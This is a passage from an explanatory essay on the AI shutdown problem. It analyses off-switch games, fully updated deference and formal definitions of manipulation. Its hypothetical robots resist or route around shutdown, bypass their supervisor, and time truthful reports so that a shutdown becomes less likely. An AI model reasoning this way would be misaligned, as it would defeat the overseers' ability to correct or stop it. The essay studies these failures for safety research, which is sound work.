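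The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever θ is. The person's orders can reveal θ to the robot, but knowing θ doesn't change its choice. The formula has a 10% chance of being faulty and θ has a 50% chance of being 1, so both are true in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each, so they add at most 1.9. The average is therefore negative no matter what the person orders.

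Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky action. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can protect herself by ordering the safe action first. A sound robot obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts the risky action anyway, which exposes the fault, and she shuts it down. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

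This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. In Carey's other scenarios, the robot can choose a route on which nobody can order a shutdown. All four scenarios contain the same sign error, and each violates at least one of the 2015 requirements.

| What the designers do about shutdown | What the robot does | Requirement broken | Average for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the robot's judgment | If faulty, ignores the order | 1 | Negative |
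| Hard-code obedience | If faulty, takes the route around the button | 2 and 4 | Negative |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down even if its formula is right | 3 | 0 |
| Instead, match the reward to what the robot expects from carrying on | If faulty, takes the route around the button for a tiny gain | 2 and 4 | Negative |

In the second scenario, the faulty robot avoids the button because it thinks the person might order a shutdown by accident. The last scenario is a simple form of utility indifference. If the detour slightly reduces the robot's utility, the robot stays within reach of the button and the person can again average 0.9. But Carey thought it just as realistic that the robot would gain a little, for instance by reusing the button's parts. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent, but then its choice is often undefined. If they let the person break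 every tie, the robot defers whenever it can affect the chance of a shutdown, which leaves it little autonomy.

The negative averages depend on Carey's numbers. With the same payoffs, if the sign error occurs in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the average is about 1.2 even without a working switch, and it stays positive until the error rate reaches about 6%. Whatever the figures, a robot with the wrong sign still breaks the requirements, because it ignores the order even if such robots are rare.

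Carey found the first failure by relaxing a premise. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about what the person wants, which a robot with the wrong formula can't do. Under that formula, shutdown is never the best choice, so the robot has to treat an order to shut down as a mistake, even when the person has chosen well. The later failures also required a new option for the robot, a way around the button. Carey specified the person's true payoffs in the game, so readers can check his results without knowing what real people want. The reason to worry about these results is that programmers make mistakes.

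Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against one such mistake, in which the robot obeys a number of early orders while checking whether its model can account for them. Carey describes a robot that passes such a check and still fails. Its model represents a good action and a bad one as a single action, and whenever the robot decides to take that action, it performs the bad one. During the trial period the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. Afterwards it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

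Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on much weaker assumptions than a correct prior and a correct reward function. He wanted a small module, with code simple enough to verify, that detects shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the programmers made serious mistakes elsewhere. Carey thought such a system could be described as an assistance game, but he did not construct one.

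### The sixth policy

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a failure that can occur without a typing error. A robot believes that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three. The robot also believes that people, left to themselves, would achieve fairly good outcomes under whichever function is right.

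Suppose the robot leans towards U₁ and starts to act on it, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are now equally likely. It has five policies to choose from:

1. Continue optimizing U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Optimize the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Write m for the best outcome the robot can reach under policy 4, and v₂ and v₃ for the outcomes people would reach if U₂ or U₃ were right. The robot prefers shutting down to the compromise if

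0.5 × U₂(m) + 0.5 × U₃(m) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃).

For example, suppose the robot could score 100 under either function, but only by scoring 0 under the other. Its best compromise would score 50 under both. People are less capable and would score 60 under the right one. Policy 1 is then worth 0, policies 2 to 4 are each worth 50, and shutting down is worth 60. The robot shuts down even though it is much better than people at optimizing a known goal, because people know which goal to pursue.

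More uncertainty makes this condition easier to meet. If 1,000 incompatible functions were equally likely and the robot could only divide its effort among them, a compromise would be worth 0.1, and people would need to do only slightly better than that. But the condition can fail if, for example, U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, since a universe filled half with each probably does better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

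Arbital then adds a sixth policy, which is to avoid shutdown, gather all the available evidence about which function is right, and optimize the result. If learning reduces the payoff by 5 units, this policy is worth 95, compared with 60 for shutting down. The robot needs information from people, but it doesn't need to obey them once it has that information. A robot that foresees this will resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

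The problem does not arise in Theorem 1 because the off-switch game ends after one decision, leaving the robot no time to learn. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a robot with other sources of the same information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

Repeating the game can make the robot stop deferring even if its beliefs contain no mistake. Suppose Rob has 100 trips to book, and Alice switches it off when it proposes the first hotel. If there were only one trip, Rob would lose nothing by complying. With 99 trips left, it does better to stay on and propose a different hotel. Alice can only leave Rob on or switch it off, so she can't reject one hotel without ending its work. If she could also answer "not that one, but stay on", a rational Alice would use the switch only if nothing else Rob might propose was worth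 having, so Rob would again have no reason to resist.

Designers might instead try to make the robot believe that it has nothing more to learn, but this undermines its reason for deferring. The robot defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on which function is right, which means it can learn by watching them. If their behaviour is unrelated to the right function, it has no reason to leave matters to them. A robot that expects no further evidence averages over the remaining functions and acts as if that average were its fixed goal. The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes from the same reasoning that an agent has a reason to be cautious only while it expects to learn more about its goal.

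*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would treat a shutdown request as a credible signal of danger, and that many such agents would then want to shut down because staying on would risk a catastrophe. But the robot can take the signal into account and carry on. After it has seen people approach the button and revised its beliefs, it has no obvious reason to think that its revised beliefs are still wrong.

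People do have such a reason, because they suspect that the robot's method of revising its beliefs is flawed. Arbital looks for a way to give the robot the same suspicion and compares the task to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever you choose will turn out to be wrong. A corrigible robot would have to believe something similar about all its conclusions except the decision to shut down. Arbital offers this only as a possible direction for research.

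### How far off is the final target?

Adding the sixth policy is enough to show that the robot stops deferring, but showing that this harms anyone requires a further premise about T, the goal the robot will have after it has learned all it can. Suppose shutting the robot down would lead to an outcome worth 60 to people. If the robot resists, they are worse off only if the outcome that is best under T is worth less than 60 to them. If T matches what they want, they get something close to the best outcome available.

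Arbital's premise is that T would probably be very far from what people want, for every initial set of beliefs anyone knows how to write down. Its evidence is that, as of 2017, critics had immediately found fault with every formal proposal. This record gives the premise some support but doesn't prove it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the premise with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people tell it that it has misunderstood them, it asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The robot was uncertain about something people cared about, and it learned from them, but its initial beliefs ruled out every goal that didn't involve paperclips.

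Russell objected that a robot would become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He added that if the true utility function is ruled out but the robot finds one that gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any rule people currently know how to state would lead to a goal whose pursuit destroys everything they value.

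Russell measures the error by how good the final outcome is for people, which is what is in dispute. A goal can agree with people's wishes in nearly every ordinary case, and yet the outcome that best satisfies it can be terrible. Suppose Rob has learned all of Alice's preferences about price and location but has no way to represent noise. Rob's forecasts of her choices may be excellent as long as most hotels are quiet. But if Rob then searches every hotel in the world for the best combination of price and location, it may well choose one beside a runway. This example doesn't show that every error is a disaster, since a noisy hotel is only a minor harm.

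Russell also said that a robot that can still learn more will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky replied that the robot will stop exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, and that it will protect itself beforehand so that it can act then. Elsewhere, Russell asked what harm there is in a robot that only keeps observing. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and said that otherwise the robot would propose it and let the person decide. The essay's author did not take a side, but thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that nobody could correct.

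Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that if the robot's initial beliefs exclude what people really want, the fault is a bad prior, and every serious version of the approach requires a prior that includes the truth. Such a prior is easy to describe, for instance as one that covers every computable utility function, but reasoning with it may be intractable. If the prior does include the truth and the robot still refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by staying on, it may be right, in which case people benefit from the refusal. If it is wrong, something has made a very capable machine believe something false. The cause could be a bug, which would threaten almost any design, or competition that rewards developers for building effective machines rather than accurate ones. On this view, fully updated deference is not a strong argument against utility uncertainty, because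 the real difficulties lie in the prior and in keeping the robot's beliefs accurate.

But designers wanted corrigibility precisely because they did not expect to solve those difficulties. A robot with a correct method for learning human values might not need a switch, but designers who doubt their method want one that works anyway. Uncertainty about utility doesn't provide that once the robot has taken all the evidence into account. There is still some room for optimism, since the robot may be far from having learned everything, and designers might improve their methods as fast as the machines improve. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepted both sides of the argument, and thought that if the other problems went away, a machine that prevented its own shutdown would be fine, and would be "aligned but not corrigible".

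### What the person cannot see

A robot can also have a reason to bypass a rational person whose payoffs it shares exactly. A footnote in the 2016 paper had mentioned that the robot might lack a crucial fact that the person has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, who helped design the original game, also considered cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't.

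In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

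| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks the human before it runs the code. With version 1.0, she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

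Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. She refuses modern code with version 1.0 and approves it with version 2.0, so it is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, the highest the two can achieve without exchanging messages. The assistant therefore does best for both of them by bypassing her half the time. She makes no mistakes under either policy, but if the assistant always asks, she has to refuse harmless legacy code because it might be modern code that would crash her computer.

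One remedy is to let the assistant tell her which code it has. She can then approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average payoff to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But they also get 2 if she tells the assistant her version and it decides alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. Judged by the shared payoffs alone, keeping her in control is therefore no better than letting the assistant decide.

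More limited remedies can backfire. A second example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the full version number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running code A at once and asking only about code B is worth 4/3, so giving her more information makes the assistant defer less. An assistant can also defer less when it has less information itself. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always defers, but adding one message to the set it can send makes it hardly ever defer.

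These results follow from relaxing one premise and calculating. They assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that the person is rational, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. It is less clear whether bypassing the person counts as a gap, since it gives her more of what the payoffs measure. But Requirement 2 forbids it, because acting at once in this game means disabling the switch. Garber and colleagues also argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximize the payoff could harm her.

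A robot at the other extreme knows everything the person knows, so it never needs to ask. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Everitt, gives conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will always shut down if an attentive person would ask it to. The conditions include the robot knowing what the person has observed and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown. Such a robot shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what she would say.

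### When Rob would rather not hear the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared Theorem 1 to a result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Neth examines what that result assumes. Suppose an agent can choose an action f now, or first learn which of several pieces of evidence E is true. Good showed that

Σ p(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum is over the possible pieces of evidence and each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the value of learning first and the right side is the value of choosing now. The proof requires that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that it is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, called conditionalization. Learning must also be free, and must leave the agent's options and utility function unchanged. If Rob's questions altered what Alice wants, for example, the last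 condition would fail.

Some designers might want a robot to give extra weight to the worst outcomes rather than maximize expected utility. Such a robot may avoid evidence that could mislead it. As an added illustration, suppose that 90 of every 100 hotels are worth 45 to Alice and the other 10 are worth −5. She always answers correctly, but Rob sometimes mishears. Rob hears a refusal for ten of the 100 hotels, of which seven are bad and three are good.

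An ordinary Rob that hears a refusal expects 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 5 = 10 from booking, so it books anyway and loses nothing by having listened. A cautious Rob starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. After a refusal, booking is worth −5 + 0.3² × 50 = −0.5, so this Rob would not book. Before asking, it compares two plans:

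- Booking without asking is worth −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5.
- Asking first is worth −5 + 0.97² × 5 + 0.87² × 45, or about 33.8.

The cautious Rob prefers not to ask, because it knows that a misheard refusal would put it off a good hotel.

Even a Rob that does maximize expected utility can stop deferring if it doubts its own reasoning. Conditionalization is so hard to compute that real machines can at best approximate it, and Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would realize that its own updating might fail. A chance that Rob will process Alice's answer backwards has the same effect as a chance that she answers wrongly. If Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, it stops asking her when the chance of processing her answer backwards is above about 1.2%.

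These failures don't refute Theorem 1 as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated it. In their game the person's decision takes effect directly, and a rational person's decision is at least as good as either alternative to waiting, whatever the value of U. Even a very cautious robot would therefore wait, without needing to update its beliefs. Neth recognizes in a footnote that the objection depends on how one reads the game. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, the danger comes from misleading signals. If Rob hears the answer and then makes its own choice, it may avoid learning, or learn and then ignore her.

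Neth's second reason for doubt is that Rob might not expect to learn Alice's actual preferences. The communication channel between them might be noisy, which engineers might be able to fix. But Alice might also lie about what she wants for strategic reasons, or deceive herself about it. Designers could try to make Rob ignore this possibility, but a robot that believed people never mislead anyone would be bad at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

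Neth grants that Rob might still defer almost all the time, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if it led to an irreversible change, and that misleading signals seem too common to assume failures will be rare. He also sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that a machine will defer, because assumptions strong enough for a proof may not hold for real machines, and weaker assumptions that cover more machines don't prove much.

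Like Garber and colleagues, Neth found his gaps by relaxing premises, and his calculations use only Rob's beliefs about Alice.

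## Can manipulation be defined without a model of the person?

Neth worried that people might mislead a robot. The designers who described corrigibility in 2015 worried that an agent might mislead people, and their description forbids it to manipulate or deceive its programmers. A model can easily represent an agent that blocks a button or takes a route around it, but an agent that talks someone out of pressing the button is harder to represent, because people also talk each other out of mistakes honestly.

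Soares and colleagues used a stand-in for manipulation in their proofs. They compared an action a⁻ with a default action a\* and required that

v_N(a⁻) < v_N(a\*) and p(press ; a⁻) < p(press ; a\*).

In words, the action loses some U_N and makes a press less likely. The factory robot fits this condition when it hides a fault.

Soares and colleagues remark that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because an agent might put extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, which reduces U_N and also reassures the programmers, making them less likely to press the button. This action fits the formula, but it is what the agent should do under requirement 4. The condition isn't necessary either. A robot that calms its supervisors with a lie while its arms are idle loses no U_N, and the arm that presses the button on tails even raises v_N. None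 of this affects the theorems built on the condition, which need only one action that fits the formula and is also manipulative. But designers couldn't use the formula to decide which actions to forbid.

### Would a better definition make penalties work?

Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception because the agent would look for ways to deceive that the definition doesn't cover. Suppose a false belief in its programmers' minds is worth 40 units to the agent, the penalty is 1,000 units, and searching for an uncovered method uses up 1 unit. If the search succeeds with probability q, its expected value is 40q − 1, so the agent searches whenever q is above 2.5%. Raising the penalty to a million wouldn't change this threshold, because the penalty doesn't apply to uncovered methods.

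If the definition is complete, q is 0, and an agent that knows this has no reason to search. This part of the argument therefore applies only to incomplete definitions, or to agents that suspect theirs is incomplete. One can easily write a complete definition by penalizing every action that changes what the programmers believe. But that would also penalize an agent for telling them that their shutdown button is broken, which an agent should do under the 2015 description. Any narrower definition has to specify which changes of belief are bad.

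Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to have no incentive to mislead people, and a penalty doesn't achieve that even if the definition is complete. If deceiving its programmers ever gains the agent 1,500 units, it will do so and accept the loss of 1,000. Nayebi avoids this by ranking separate terms for deference, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, so that no gain on a lower term, such as the task, can make up for a loss on a higher one, such as truthfulness. But a term that rewards only truthfulness gives the agent no reason to prefer one true statement to another.

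### A true report on a Friday afternoon

Suppose the factory robot has changed how it packs parcels, and 2 in 100 now break. The supervisor has heard complaints, fears the rate is worse, and is thinking of switching the robot off. The robot could tell her at once that 2 parcels in 100 break and 98 arrive intact. Or it could wait until Friday afternoon, when she is tired and about to decide, and tell her only that 98 in 100 arrive intact. Both reports are true. The robot loses 0.1 units of work by making either one, and shutdown is worth 0 to it.

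| The robot's choice | Chance of a press | U_N without a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 50% | 10 | 5.00 |
| Report plainly at once | 30% | 9.9 | 6.93 |
| Report favourably on Friday | 10% | 9.9 | **8.91** |

The robot waits for Friday. Compared with saying nothing, both the Friday report and the plain report meet the 2015 condition for manipulation, because sending either one loses the robot 0.1 units and makes a button press less likely. If sending a report lost it nothing, neither would meet the condition.

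### Definitions based on causes

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when an agent has an incentive to control something. They draw the situation as a diagram, with arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a given situation, if for every optimal policy

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Here d is an alternative decision. On the left side, the agent does what it was going to do, but X takes the value it would have had under d. If that changes the agent's expected utility, influencing X is useful to the agent. They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to its utility.

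For the robot, let X be the press and let d be saying nothing. If the robot sends its Friday report but the chance of a press stays at 50%, it expects 0.5 × 9.9 = 4.95 instead of 8.91, so it has a control incentive on the press. If it could only give the plain report, it would expect 4.95 instead of 6.93, so it would still have the incentive. To apply the path test, we need to know even less, only that the supervisor might react to what the robot tells her. But the definition describes the robot's situation, so it can't identify which of two messages is manipulative.

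A definition of intent can do this in some cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that you intend an effect if you wouldn't have acted without it. They compare an action a with a reference set of alternatives, REF(a). The agent intends to affect some variables O if O belongs to a set O′ for which

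E[u ; a] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u ; a′, with O′ as it would be under a],

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies this. In words, if someone guaranteed the effects in O′, an alternative would be at least as good for the agent. The agent intends a particular outcome if it also considers that outcome possible and ranks it highest among the possible values of O.

Suppose the designers now give the robot 4 extra units whenever the supervisor knows the breakage rate. Suppose also that she presses the button 30% of the time if she knows the rate, however she learned it, except that the Friday timing and wording lower this to 10%. The robot's alternative is to say nothing.

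| What someone guarantees | Value of saying nothing, compared with the plain report | Value of saying nothing, compared with the Friday report |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the rate | **11.0** | 11.0 |
| The chance of a press is as low as after the report | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Both | 11.0 | **13.0** |
| *Value of the report itself* | *10.93* | *12.91* |

A robot that can only report plainly would have no reason to speak if she already knew the rate, so it intends to inform her and doesn't intend to prevent a press. The robot that waits for Friday would have no reason to speak only if someone guaranteed both that she knew the rate and that there would be no press, so it intends both effects. The definition separates the two robots by their goals and their forecasts of her behaviour, without using information about what she wants. But without the 4 extra units, even the plain reporter intends to prevent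 a press, because staying switched on is then its only reason to speak.

The result also depends on which variables the model uses. If a single variable stands for everything she takes from the Friday report, fixing that variable fixes both her knowledge and the chance of a press. The smallest set then contains only that variable, and the robot no longer counts as intending to prevent the press. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this kind of dependence in an example where an agent diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person and stops before it reaches five others. The agent intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but also intends the death if one variable covers both.

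Which effects count as intended also depends on the reference set, the alternatives to which the action is compared. Someone who takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend intends both effects if the alternative is no job, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set may include what society regards as the moral choice, so the definition can depend on a judgment about how people ought to act.

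Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two errors in this account using the example of a program that recommends videos. The program gains when a user watches, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it can't make the user fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. The definition therefore counts something the program can't influence as intended, and leaves out the ordinary watching that explains the program's choices. In the repaired definition, an agent intends an outcome only when its decision makes a difference, so the robot's report doesn't intentionally prevent anything on days when the supervisor would have left the button alone anyway.

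Ward and colleagues also propose a test that needs no access to an agent's goals. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. For example, one could lock the button and see whether the robot still waits until Friday. But the test can go wrong. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. It more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Readers reach this explanation because they know why a system might refuse, and that knowledge is not in the formula.

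### Definitions based on the person's mind

Several recent definitions depend on how a message affects the person who receives it. *AI Deception* (2025) calls a signal deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This definition makes no claim about what an AI intends. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that such behavioural definitions can't show that a system produced a false statement because it would mislead. A language model may repeat a popular misconception only because its training made that wording likely.

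The Friday report contains no false statements, but it might still give the supervisor a false belief. If other packing machines break one parcel in a thousand, she may conclude from the cheerful wording that 98 in 100 is a good result. *AI Deception* would count the report as deceptive if this happened systematically, but not if she drew no false conclusion and was merely too tired to object. Applying this definition requires knowing what she infers and whether it is true, but not what she wants.

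*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a special case of harmful manipulation, which it defines as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". By this definition, the Friday report is manipulative if the robot chose the time because the supervisor would be too tired to think. One could test whether tiredness matters by giving the same report to rested supervisors and comparing how often they press the button, but someone must still decide that the rested supervisors are reasoning properly. That seems obvious for tiredness, but less so when a supervisor is angry about the broken parcels, since her anger might cloud her judgment or reflect how much the parcels matter.

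Wording causes similar disagreements. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, counts framings, information and arguments as persuasion, and reserves the term "deception" for false inputs. By those definitions, the Friday report is persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) warns that emotional framing can sway people regardless of an argument's merits, and says manipulation often works by hiding the influencer's intentions.

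Testing for concealment seems to require little knowledge of anyone's wishes, but it can miss some manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. Suppose the robot also told the supervisor that it had waited until Friday because she would then be less likely to switch it off. If the chance of her pressing the button rose back to 30%, the influence must have depended on secrecy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that some manipulation is open, and gives guilt trips as the classic example. The robot might truthfully tell the supervisor that a child's birthday present will arrive late if she presses the button, and she could give in even though she saw exactly what it was doing.

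The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. This definition requires more information about the supervisor than any other discussed here.

| Definition | Does the Friday report count? | What one must know about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' stand-in | Yes, but so does the plain report | How often she presses after each message |
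| Everitt and colleagues' control incentive | The incentive exists, whichever report the robot can give | That she might react to a message |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's intent | The robot intends to prevent a press, in the model with separate variables | How the robot expects her to react |
| *AI Deception* | Only if she draws a false conclusion | What she comes to believe |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Yes, if the robot chose the time to bypass her reasoning | When she is reasoning properly |
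| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | It is rational persuasion only if she authentically endorses the result | What she would endorse |

The second and third rows concern incentive and intent, which are not necessarily the same as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses the control incentive as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm.

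### Are causes enough for safety?

On one view, designers don't need to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because an agent that gains nothing by influencing a decision has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Everitt and colleagues show how this could work for a program that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program has an incentive to shape those opinions. The researchers propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase its reward, provided the predictions reflect the user as they were before the posts affected them.

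The causal definition can also reveal a gap without any information about people. *Human Control* says that indifference methods remove the control incentive on the shutdown instruction. This is true of the 2015 function if the agent observes only whether someone presses the button, but it is false in the coin example. There, the agent expects 10 with the arm. If the arm and its correction term of 10 stayed in place (with U_S set to 0), but the button were pressed as it would have been without the arm, one time in ten whatever the coin shows, the agent would expect 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. The difference means that the agent has an incentive to control the button.

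Everitt and colleagues list limits of their method. Designers must know the causal relationships, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The definition also ignores side effects. A robot that accidentally makes its supervisor less watchful has no incentive to control her decision, but she may still press the button too late.

An agent that has no stake in a person's decision also has no reason to inform her. *Human Control* makes this objection to causal indifference, the version based on Taylor's rule. If the packing robot doesn't care whether the supervisor presses the button and gets nothing for informing her, giving either report only loses it 0.1 units. It therefore says nothing, and she decides without knowing how many parcels break. The designers could restore the 4 units for informing her, but they would then have to define when she is informed. If she counts as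 informed when she is tired on a Friday and hears that 98 parcels in 100 arrive intact, the robot has no reason to prefer the plain report. If she doesn't, the designers need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

The opposing position is that nobody can define manipulation without an account of what the person would want on reflection. Two supervisors might react identically to the Friday report, each pressing the button 10% of the time. On Monday, one is glad that the robot reminded her, just before she decided, of the parcels that had arrived safely. The other feels that it caught him at a weak moment. Everything up to the decision is the same in both cases, including the robot's goals and forecasts, so a definition that uses only those facts must classify the two reports alike. Anyone who thinks that the robot manipulated only the second supervisor needs a definition that uses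 other facts, such as what each supervisor would want on reflection.

A defender of causal definitions could add Monday's reaction to the diagram, as a prediction of what each supervisor will do when rested and fully informed. This is still a model of human behaviour. But the supervisors might react differently after a weekend of listening to the robot, or after a colleague had frightened them. Somebody has to choose which reaction shows what a supervisor really wants, and the predictions can't determine that choice. A general rule may be enough, such as trusting people's judgment when they are rested, informed and free from pressure. The designers could apply it without knowing any supervisor's particular wishes, but they would need a view about which conditions let people judge well. *Human Control* goes further and uses the person's utility function to define whether she is giving the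 right shutdown instructions.

The causal approach is most convincing for an agent that doesn't need to tell its operators anything relevant to shutdown. But the 2015 description of corrigibility requires the agent to report broken safety measures, and these reports are meant to influence what the programmers do.

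## Were the written requirements what designers intended?

Critics have measured most of the agents so far against the five requirements of 2015, but Soares and colleagues raised doubts about that list in the paper that proposed it, and later researchers added some conditions and dropped others. Each revision implies that an agent could meet every requirement on the earlier list and still disappoint people, because the list lacked a requirement they wanted or included one they didn't want.

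### How much is obedience worth?

One doubt raised in 2015 concerns the tension between the requirement to build only obedient machines and the requirement to otherwise maximize U_N. An agent that writes the halting code for its construction project gives up a little U_N, and the list doesn't specify how much it should be willing to give up.

In a footnote, Soares and colleagues reject the obvious reply that obedience should always come first. They expect that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

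Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heavy machinery has a 10% chance of ignoring a command to halt. Each test of the code takes 1 unit of work and removes 90% of the remaining risk, so the first test lowers the risk to 1%, the second to 0.1% and the third to 0.01%. The risk never reaches zero, so an agent that puts obedience above everything else keeps testing and never starts building. If the designers would give up 2 units of work to lower the risk by one percentage point, the first test is worth 18 units, the second 1.8 and the third 0.18. The agent should then run two tests, because the third is worth less than the work it takes. If the designers would give up 20 units per point, the agent should run three tests, and if they would give up only 0.1 units, it should run none.

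Calculation shows that the two requirements conflict, but it can't determine how much work to give up for a safer shutdown. Somebody has to decide that, and the designers hadn't.

### When has an agent shut down?

Soares and colleagues could imagine a simple shutdown for an agent that runs on one computer and has hardly interacted with the outside world. The agent would save its state to disk and turn off the power. They had no such answer for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

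Requiring that agent to make the site safe before it stops could backfire. They warn that any shutdown policy under which the agent disposes of dangerous materials seems open to "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for a result that satisfies the wording of a goal but violates its intent. For example, an agent that may stop only when the site is free of hazards could keep finding new ones and continue working for years.

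Eight years later, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt wrote in *Human Control* that researchers had given the question little attention. They added that switching off a system could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and could achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, they wrote, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. But an agent may need several hours to hand over an electricity network, and it would still decide who has electricity during that time.

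Formal models usually take complete shutdown for granted. In Thornley's model, the agent shuts down immediately when someone presses the button, and nothing happens afterwards. In Carey and Everitt's, a variable records whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down, but the model doesn't include a way to determine this. One reader of Thornley's theorems thought this assumption hid a serious difficulty. Almost no formal framework for decisions can distinguish creating a new agent from doing anything else, so shutting down the original agent doesn't automatically stop what it has started. The reader wanted a corrigible agent to limit its influence from the start, which would make the requirement apply to everything the agent does before shutdown rather than to the moment of shutdown.

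### An informed person and a harmless shutdown

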